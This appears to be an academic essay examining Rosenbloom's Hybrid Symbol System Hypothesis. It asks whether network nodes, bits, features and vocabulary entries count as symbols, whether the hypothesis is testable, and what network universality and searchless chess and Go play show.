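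But a symbolic program also runs the same if its symbols are renamed consistently. The algebra program would run as before if LEFT were replaced with another name everywhere, but would fail if it were replaced in only half the places. Exchanging A and B completely is like the consistent replacement, and exchanging only their outgoing weights is like the inconsistent one. The identity of LEFT also depends on how the rest of the program uses it, so a node's dependence on its wiring doesn't make it less distinct than a traditional symbol.

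Duplicate nodes are a harder case. Rosenbloom tells nodes apart by their location, but the two X's in 5X + 2 = 3X + 10 also have different locations and are the same symbol. Suppose we replace B with two nodes, B1 and B2, each with B's incoming weights and half its outgoing weight. The output for "dog" is still 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6, and the outputs for all other words are also unchanged. B1 and B2 always hold the same number and have the same effect. They are two symbols if we go by location, but two tokens of one symbol under Rosenbloom's extensional definition, in which a symbol is a set of tokens that the system does not distinguish. Ordinary training would never separate them, because it would adjust their weights by the same amounts.

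Nodes are rarely exact duplicates in practice, because training usually starts from random weights. A designer can also make the nodes in a layer distinct from the start by giving each a different set of permitted links, one of the methods that *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes. But in an ordinary network, where every node links to every node in the next layer, only the weights distinguish one node in a layer from another, and Rosenbloom's scheme treats weights as metadata.

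### Choosing the axes

In some parts of a network we can replace the nodes with quite different ones. Suppose A and B did not apply the rectifier, which turns negative totals into 0. We could then replace them with two new nodes, S for their sum and D for their difference. With suitable weights (0.6 and 0.6 into S, 1.0 and −1.4 into D, and 0.75 and −0.25 from them to Y), the network would give the same outputs:

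| Input | A | B | Output | S | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

S and D are distinct and contain no smaller atoms, so by those criteria they could be the network's symbols just as A and B could. The rectifier settles which pair qualifies. It acts on each node's total separately, so the output depends on which totals the network computes. If S and D apply the rectifier, D becomes 0 for "cat" and the output falls to 0.675.

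Researchers say that a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual nodes are natural units rather than one arbitrary choice of axes among many. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this matters in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer of a transformer contains a small feedforward network. They looked for the smallest set of units that could make the model perform a task, such as choosing the right verb after "The parents", while they fixed all the other units at their average activations. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used the feedforward networks' inner nodes, to which the nonlinear function applies, than when they used the networks' outputs, to which it does not. With a better way of choosing nodes, about 200 were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly.

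This is good evidence that some nodes are genuine units, but it doesn't extend to every number in a transformer. An attention head compares vectors to decide which words to draw information from, and Zhao and colleagues show that these vectors allow any reversible change of axes without affecting the result. Rosenbloom could still call each number's place an atom, but his definition would give no reason to prefer the places the programmer happened to use.

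### Bits

A digital computer usually stores an activation such as 0.6 as a string of 16 or 32 bits. Each bit position is distinct from the others and contains no smaller atoms. By Rosenbloom's definition, each position is therefore a symbol, and a node is a structure of 16 or 32 symbols.

Chalmers defended Lisp atoms against a similar objection by pointing out that any other string of bits would work as well if the programmer used it consistently. That defence fails for 0.6 because its bits encode a quantity. The computer's circuits add and multiply them according to their positions, so an arbitrary replacement would ruin the arithmetic.

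A better reply is that the bits belong to one implementation of the network. The same network can run with fewer bits per number, or on a device that holds its activations as voltages, and give nearly the same answers. The bits are therefore no more part of the network than ink strokes are part of the algebra program. This answers the objection only if we first choose a level of description, because for an engineer designing the chip, the bits are the atoms.

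### Many features in one node

Patterns across several nodes may also qualify as the atoms of a trained network. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can represent more features than it has nodes, where a feature is some property of the input, such as being written in French. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours and two nodes. Red is the pattern (1, 0), green is roughly (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is roughly (−0.5, −0.87).

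To read off a colour, we multiply the two activations by the matching numbers in that colour's pattern, add the results and apply the rectifier. When only red is present, the reading for red is 1, and the readings for green and blue are −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 0. Two nodes can therefore represent three colours without error, as long as only one appears at a time. When red and green appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and both colours read 0.5 instead of 1, so superposition suits features that seldom occur together.

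Neither node here stands for a colour. The first has an activation of 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue, and the second is positive for green, negative for blue and 0 for red. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), superposition definitely occurs in some small networks that researchers built to study it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as still a hypothesis for large language models. Nodes that respond to several unrelated things are common in those models, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that they can have other causes. Even a network with enough nodes to give each feature its own may spread the features over several nodes, much as S and D each mix A and B.

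On either explanation, a critic could say that the features are the real atoms, and that a node's activation is a sum of contributions from several of them. A feature spread over many nodes could still be an atom because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn noted, a representation can be physically distributed without having meaningful parts.

Rosenbloom has two good replies. His atoms need not stand for anything, so a node's lack of meaning doesn't stop it from being an atom. And the contributions divide the number at the node, but not the node itself, which passes on only the total.

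The features that researchers have extracted also make poor atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The researcher chooses the length of the list, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 for the language model GPT-2 Small. When Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the features, many decomposed into other features. For example, a feature for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

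Leask and colleagues argue that autoencoders with longer lists of features tend to learn compounds such as "blue square", because training rewards using few features at a time. Six features are enough to cover three colours and three shapes, but describing a blue square then takes two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it takes only one. They conclude that the choice of list length is subjective, and they are unsure whether a basic set of units exists at all.

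Nodes don't depend on a researcher's choice of list, and Arora and colleagues could account for the choice of verb with about as few nodes as learned features. But single nodes seem to matter less in large models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on neurons that detect French text. Switching one off raised the prediction error on such text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. They also cite a study in which random directions through a layer showed coherent patterns about as often as its neurons did. A node is more clearly a unit of calculation than a unit of meaning, and Rosenbloom's definition requires only that it be a unit of calculation.

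### Smooth numbers

Symbols are usually discrete. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this precise for notations such as alphabets, in which many different marks count as the same character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) gives his two conditions on the marks:

- Disjointness: no mark belongs to more than one character.
- Finite differentiation: it is always possible, in principle, to determine which character a mark belongs to.

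All the marks for one character are also interchangeable, so it makes no difference which style of "a" a printer uses. A digital thermometer meets these conditions because its display always has a definite reading. A column of mercury doesn't, because between any two heights there is another that could mean a different temperature.

Activations seem to be like the mercury. If A's activation rises from 0.6 to 0.601, the output rises by 0.0005, so the two values are not interchangeable. On a digital computer, however, the number of possible values is finite. Shi and colleagues give the limit for m nodes with activations between −R and R that a reader can distinguish in steps of δ:

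number of states ≤ (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ

Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, point out that models of the kind Smolensky called subsymbolic nearly always use digital numbers. For example, two nodes with activations between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.1, have at most 21² = 441 states. Eliasmith and Bechtel conclude that the distinction between digital and analog is the wrong way to separate symbolic models from subsymbolic ones.

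They are right about the models, but the digits come from the computer that runs them. Engineers could instead build a network as a physical device in which many units work at once and voltages vary smoothly. A program simulating this device would manipulate symbols for its voltages, but the device itself would not. Similarly, simulating the weather on a computer doesn't make the weather a symbol system. So the fact that today's networks run on digital computers is no reason to think that networks as such have discrete symbols.

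In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that spike trains, the sequences of brief pulses that neurons send, are neither strings of digits nor continuous signals. Each spike either occurs or doesn't, which makes it look like a digit, but what matters is how often the spikes come and when, and these vary by degrees. They concluded that neural computation is its own kind of computation. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), a post on The Brains Blog, Piccinini allowed that some neural signals might be digital or nearly so. *Toward Analog Neural Computation* also rejects the digital view, but holds that the brain is an analog computer, on a broader account of analog computing.

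Rosenbloom can avoid taking a side by treating each neuron as an atom and its firing rate as metadata. The atoms are then discrete even if the firing rates vary continuously. A thermostat can be described the same way, as one atom with a voltage as its metadata.

### What is left for the atom

Treating all continuous values as metadata leaves it unclear what role the atom still has. The input nodes are the same for every word, so Rosenbloom has to let the whole structure, including its numbers, designate.

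The places do matter, though. The code for "dog" is (1.0, 0.5) and the code for "cat" is (0.5, 1.0). Without the places, each code is just a 1.0 and a 0.5, and we could not tell them apart. The atom determines which weights a number is multiplied by.

An activation of 0.6 at A also has no significance apart from A's own links. If we double the weights into A and halve the weight out of it, A's activation for "dog" rises from 0.6 to 1.2, but the output is still 0.6. Zhao and colleagues list this rescaling among the changes that don't affect the output of networks with rectifiers.

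A node is thus more like a role, such as the subject of a sentence, than like the word that fills it. "Placeholder", which Rosenbloom considers compatible with "atom", describes a node better than "atom" does. In the algebra program, the place to the left of the equals sign is a position that symbols can occupy, not a symbol itself. Newell and Simon counted such positions among the physical relations between symbols. Rosenbloom can call positions symbols, but his hybrid symbols then include both items that have numbers attached and places that hold numbers, which are rather different things.

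### The vocabulary of a language model

The clearest atoms in neural networks are the entries in a language model's vocabulary. Before the model processes a text, a program splits the text into pieces from this fixed list, such as words or parts of words. Engineers call these pieces tokens, but in the type-token distinction, each entry on the list is a type and each occurrence in a text is a token.

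A vocabulary entry easily meets Rosenbloom's two conditions, because each entry has its own number in the vocabulary and the model receives it whole, without the letters that spell it. Unlike a node, an entry can occur many times in one text, with the model starting from the same learned vector each time, and it can be combined with other entries in almost any order. Entries also satisfy Goodman's conditions, because it is always clear which entry is which. At the model's output, each entry is an ordinary hybrid symbol, with its own node whose activation determines the probability that the entry comes next.

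As expected in the swap test, nothing would change if we exchanged the list numbers of "dog" and "cat" everywhere, along with everything the model had learned about each. If we exchanged only their input vectors, the model would process "dog" as "cat" and "cat" as "dog". Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider the case where two entries have exactly the same vector. The model could not distinguish a prompt containing one from the same prompt containing the other. The two would still be separate entries on the list, but the network would treat them as one symbol, like B1 and B2.

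Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in standard transformers with smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost certainly produce different vectors at the last position. The result holds for random starting weights and after any finite amount of training by gradient descent. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

They used this result to recover the exact text from a model's inner activations. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The vector at the first position depends only on the first entry, so one can run the model on a, b and c in turn and see which produces the same vector. Once a matches, one tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" for the second position. The method needs the vectors at every position in a layer.

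The theorem shows that different prompts lead to different internal states, but this is not enough to show that a language model contains discrete symbols, because the states may have no reusable parts. The theorem is equally true of an untrained model with random weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten entries each, and a network could give each its own vector without any of them sharing a part for "dog". Such a network would be like the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, in which knowing one sentence doesn't help with the next. McCoy's experiments are the relevant evidence on whether the vectors have reusable parts, and they concern patterns over many nodes.

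The vocabulary also comes from a program that runs before the network. Rosenbloom treated this kind of encoding as external when he analysed his own example, and a network that steers a vehicle from camera images has no vocabulary. Vocabulary entries combine freely, and many of them stand for things, so they would count as symbols under much stricter definitions than his. His minimal definition makes a difference only for the nodes between input and output, where the atoms are locations and nearly all the information is in the numbers at those locations.

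## Whether so broad a definition leaves a testable hypothesis

Nodes, bits and vocabulary entries can all be atoms, and Rosenbloom counts any system that includes even minimal symbols as a symbol system "of some sort". Under his HSSH, general intelligence requires a hybrid symbol system. That claim is interesting only if some systems are not hybrid symbol systems, because otherwise it would be true whatever intelligence turned out to be.

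### Systems the definition might exclude

We can find out how much the definition excludes by applying it to simple systems that nobody would call intelligent.

| System | Possible atoms | Numbers attached | Hybrid symbol system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, such as a phone book | the names | none, unless presence counts as 1 | a symbol system, and hybrid if presence counts |
| Linear regression | the variables | their values | yes |
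| Thermostat | the wire from the sensor | its voltage | yes |
| Analog computer | the wires between components | their voltages | yes |
| Temperature across a metal plate | none that the plate itself separates | | probably not |

The regression might estimate a house's price as 20,000 plus 3,000 for each square metre and 10,000 for each room. A house with 100 square metres and four rooms would then be estimated at 360,000. A network with two input nodes, one output node and no nonlinear function can do the same calculation, so anyone who accepts Rosenbloom's reading of networks as symbol systems has to accept the regression as one too.

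An analog computer might model a weight bouncing on a spring, with one voltage for the weight's height and another for its speed. The voltages vary smoothly, but the wires that carry them are separate, which is all the definition requires.

The plate is the hardest case. Heat spreads through it until the temperatures settle into a smooth pattern that solves an equation, so the plate computes something in a loose sense. Any division of it into regions is one we impose. If atoms have to be units for the system itself, as Rosenbloom presumably intends, the definition excludes the plate, because nothing in the plate handles a point as a unit. Without that requirement, every point could count as an atom, since a point contains no smaller points and differs from all the others.

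None of the five is a physical symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, because none can create and modify an unlimited number of expressions. In 1980 Newell argued that symbolic programs were far ahead of the alternatives, which he named as robots driven directly by circuits, neural nets, and pattern recognition by direct circuitry and analogue computation. Under the wider definition, all of these seem to be hybrid symbol systems. The failure of rivals was part of the case for the PSSH, but the HSSH has hardly any rivals left whose failure could support it.

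### What could refute the HSSH

The sufficiency half is the claim that *some* hybrid symbol systems can be generally intelligent, so it would be false only if no such system could be, at any size and with any weights. If neurons are atoms with firing rates attached, people are hybrid symbol systems, and a single person makes the claim true. Touretzky and Pomerleau made much the same complaint about Vera and Simon's version of the PSSH.

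The necessity half is riskier in principle, because one generally intelligent system that isn't a symbol system would refute it. But a computer program could hardly be that system, because every program on a digital computer works with separate stored items, and nearly every one uses some numbers to decide what to do next. Even a program that simulated the metal plate would divide it into a grid of cells, each with a temperature. The counterexample would have to be a physical device, or an organism, whose intelligence didn't come from the interaction of separate parts.

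A purely classical program may still be an exception, if we don't count presence and absence as numbers. The HSSH predicts that no such program will ever be generally intelligent, but this applies to very few of the programs anyone has tried to build. The chess programs of Newell and Simon's day already scored positions with numbers to choose between moves.

Rosenbloom names quantum effects as a "potential chink in the armor" of his hypotheses. Even these might fit the definition. A quantum computer has separate parts, called qubits. Two qubits can be entangled, in which case neither has a complete state of its own and it takes four numbers to describe the pair. But Rosenbloom allows structures as well as single symbols to have metadata, so he could treat the pair as a structure with four numbers attached. Whether a quantum mind would refute the HSSH therefore depends on how broadly he would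 define "hybrid".

### How much network successes support the necessity claim

Rosenbloom counts the successes of neural networks as evidence for both halves of the HSSH. This is fair for sufficiency, since networks might have turned out to be useless and their successes show what hybrid systems can do, but the same reasoning does not extend to necessity.

If every generally intelligent system must be a hybrid symbol system, then the next successful system is certain to be one. If the claim is false, the next successful system might be of another kind. Call the probability of this q. The probability that it is a hybrid symbol system anyway is then 1 − q. By Bayes' theorem, each successful system that turns out to be a hybrid symbol system multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

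1 / (1 − q)

Suppose we start with a probability of 50% that the claim is true, and that the successes are independent of one another:

| q | After one success | After ten successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The successes of neural networks belong near the bottom of this table. Engineers ran nearly all of these networks on digital computers, and almost anything they could have built on those computers would have satisfied the definition, whether or not intelligence requires hybrid symbols. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined someone who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The catch doesn't support this conclusion, because the net could not have caught anything shorter.

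The PSSH does better by this test. Researchers in the 1970s were building several kinds of machine that were not physical symbol systems, so q was well above zero and the symbolic programs' lead was evidence for the PSSH. The later success of networks could count against it for the same reason.

### The Turing tarpit

The worry that a hypothesis about symbol systems might be trivially true is almost as old as the PSSH. Newell called one form of it the "Turing tarpit". Derthick and Plaut (1986), in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, explained that symbol systems are sufficient for any behaviour because they are universal. Accepting the sufficiency half of the hypothesis on this basis blurs important differences in structure. For example, a program that solves equations step by step and a program that simulates a brain neuron by neuron are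 both symbol systems, but only the first works the way Newell and Simon thought a mind works. Derthick and Plaut therefore required that a symbol system reach general intelligence without simulating a non-symbolic system. With this restriction, the sufficiency claim could be false.

They then applied the PSSH to networks and found three kinds:

- Some networks contain explicit rules. In one by Touretzky and Hinton, each if-then rule had its own set of units. Derthick and Plaut considered it a symbol system, and joked that people who insist on treating it as something else because it consists of units are stuck in the "Touretzky tarpit".
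- Some only behave as if they followed rules. The past-tense network does so once it has learned its verbs, but nothing in it designates a rule. It is a symbol system only on a weaker version of the PSSH.
- Some don't follow rules even in their behaviour. The past-tense network is like this while it is still learning, as it shifts gradually from one way of forming a past tense to another.

They concluded from this that either the PSSH is false or networks of the third kind can never get from narrow tasks to general intelligence. The HSSH has no such testable consequence, because all three kinds are hybrid symbol systems.

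Rosenbloom avoids the original Turing tarpit, which hides the differences between universal systems, because he wants sufficiency to rest on what existing systems can do. But his definition creates a wider version of the problem by hiding the differences between nearly all systems that have parts.

### What the definition is good for

The best defence of Rosenbloom is that his vocabulary lets us state more interesting hypotheses than the HSSH. His tree of optional properties (composition, three kinds of designation and an attached number) allows 32 kinds of symbol. We can ask which of these properties general intelligence requires, instead of arguing about whether networks are symbol systems.

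Evidence could change the answers to some of these questions. If intelligence requires symbols that combine freely, then thermostats and regressions are not intelligent, and neither is any network whose nodes only appear in one fixed order. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about. We could ask the same question without calling a node a symbol, so the tree is more useful than the minimal definition at its root.

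One could also defend the HSSH as a framework for research. Newell compared the PSSH to the theory of evolution and the cell doctrine in biology, neither of which depends on a single experiment. But the cell doctrine could have been wrong about the nervous system, which Camillo Golgi believed was one continuous net. It took detailed work with microscopes to establish that neurons are separate cells.

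Rosenbloom's claim about time scales is easier to test than the HSSH. Someone could refute it by building a human-like mind that did all its statistics by manipulating classical symbols and still ran at human speed.

He leaves open whether a cognitive architecture needs classical symbols, but evidence could answer that question too. A network with the full range of human abilities and no classical symbols would show that they aren't needed. The claim that they are needed is therefore one of the most testable hypotheses in his paper, though he doesn't assert it. He offers two pieces of evidence about which properties matter, one about universality and one about board games.

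### Networks as universal computers

Rosenbloom notes that some networks are known to be universal, citing *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991). In that paper, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a fixed network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Their network is recurrent, meaning its activations feed back into it at every step. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and turns totals below 0 into 0 and totals above 1 into 1.

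To simulate a Turing machine, a network with a fixed number of units has to store an unlimited memory. A machine with three counters can do anything a Turing machine can, so Siegelmann and Sontag stored each count in the digits of a single activation. A count of 3 becomes the binary fraction 0.111, which is 0.875 in decimal.

- To add one, the network halves the number and adds a half, which gives 0.9375, or 0.1111 in binary.
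- To subtract one, it doubles the number and subtracts 1, which gives 0.75, or 0.11 in binary.
- To test for zero, it doubles the number and cuts it off at 1. The result is 0 if the count is zero and 1 otherwise.

The proof requires activations with as many digits as the count, and no rounding. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the scheme works up to a count of 24. At 25 the activation rounds to exactly 1, and from then on subtracting one gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the network can no longer track the count. Siegelmann and Sontag also set aside training and practicality, so they proved that such a network exists but not that any training procedure would find it. In a note, they add that the construction is exponentially slower than the machine it simulates. Siegelmann (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, largely removed this slowdown, with a universal network of about 1,000 units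 and a simulation whose running time grows only in proportion to the original's.

The theorem is awkward evidence for a view based on atoms. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that a fixed number of units that are only on or off can compute no more than a finite-state machine. The network's unlimited memory is therefore all in the digits of its activations, which Rosenbloom calls metadata, while the number of symbols never changes. Newell and Simon's systems, by contrast, are universal because they can build ever more expressions from a limited set of symbols.

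Results about transformers are closer to Newell and Simon's picture. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account, is long enough. The text then serves as the memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer of a common design, with finite precision, cannot do this for inputs of every length. It cannot even do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, because rounding makes the codes for positions in the text repeat and turns some of the weights between distant words into zero. The two results seem to differ mainly in whether the window may grow to suit the problem.

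Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent is universal if it combines transformers with a separate memory and simple tools in a loop. Forty years earlier, Derthick and Plaut had similarly argued that a network cannot be universal if all its knowledge is in one finite structure, and that Touretzky and Hinton's network becomes universal at the point where it separates its memory from the units that act on it.

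If this is right, universality depends on a lasting store of expressions that other processes can read and change. Newell and Simon required such a store, and Rosenbloom made it optional. It is less clear whether intelligence needs one too, since people don't have unlimited memories either, at least without pencil and paper.

### Board games without search

Rosenbloom's other evidence is that by 2023 no network had "solved combinatorial board games" without explicit search. He presumably meant strong play, because nobody has solved chess or Go in the mathematical sense of knowing the result of perfect play, even with search. If so, the claim was already doubtful when he made it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs (2022)* estimated that the network in KataGo, a leading Go program, played like a weak professional without search, with a rating of about 2738 on a list of professional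 players. It became superhuman with more than about 128 simulated continuations per move.

In Ruoss and colleagues' own chess tournament, one of Leela's networks, playing without search, rated higher than the searchless transformer they had trained. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer designed around the geometry of the board, with one vector per square. It rates 2466 on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' largest model rates 2299, which implies that it would score about 72% in games between them. Both programs choose a move by having the network evaluate every legal move, which a sceptic could call a search one move deep. But the newer network still rates 2374 when it picks a move in a single pass, with less than a fiftieth of the calculation that the older model needs.

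How strong this is in human terms is uncertain. In *CHSM8 (2026)*, Ruoss and colleagues' largest model rates 2505 against Stockfish, well above its rating among programs and well below the 2895 it reached against people online. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks, noting that online ratings run well above ratings from games over the board and that nobody has evaluated the networks at slow time limits. Ruoss and colleagues' program also had some help from Stockfish, which does search. When its network rated each of the top five moves almost certain to win, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

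The larger qualification is that these networks learned from search. Stockfish used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time to produce Ruoss and colleagues' training data. Monroe and colleagues trained their network to reproduce the choices of a version of Leela that considered 600 positions per move. Miłosz and colleagues trained that network further on games against itself, with no search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength barely changed. So far, playing at this level without search seems to depend on having first learned from search.

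Search also still helps a lot during play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess (2026)* reports a network rated 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. By the usual rating formula, the version without search would score about one point in 10,000 games against the version with it.

Rosenbloom mentioned search because it composes new structures while it runs. A network might do some of this internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. This had an unusually large effect when the square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. On average, it reduced the odds of the right first move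 as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13% would, compared with a fall from 50% to about 37% for the most influential unrelated square. A simple classifier could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varied a great deal with the position.

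This look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, at each layer, the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the move at a middle layer was the winning one, often a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced it with something safer. When they adjusted the activations to counteract the preference for safety, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of these cases.

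Rosenbloom's statement is therefore no longer true if "solved" means playing better than nearly all people, but it is still true if "solved" means keeping up with the best programs that search. The remaining gap may come from the network's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before answering, whereas a search program can keep constructing new positions until its time runs out.
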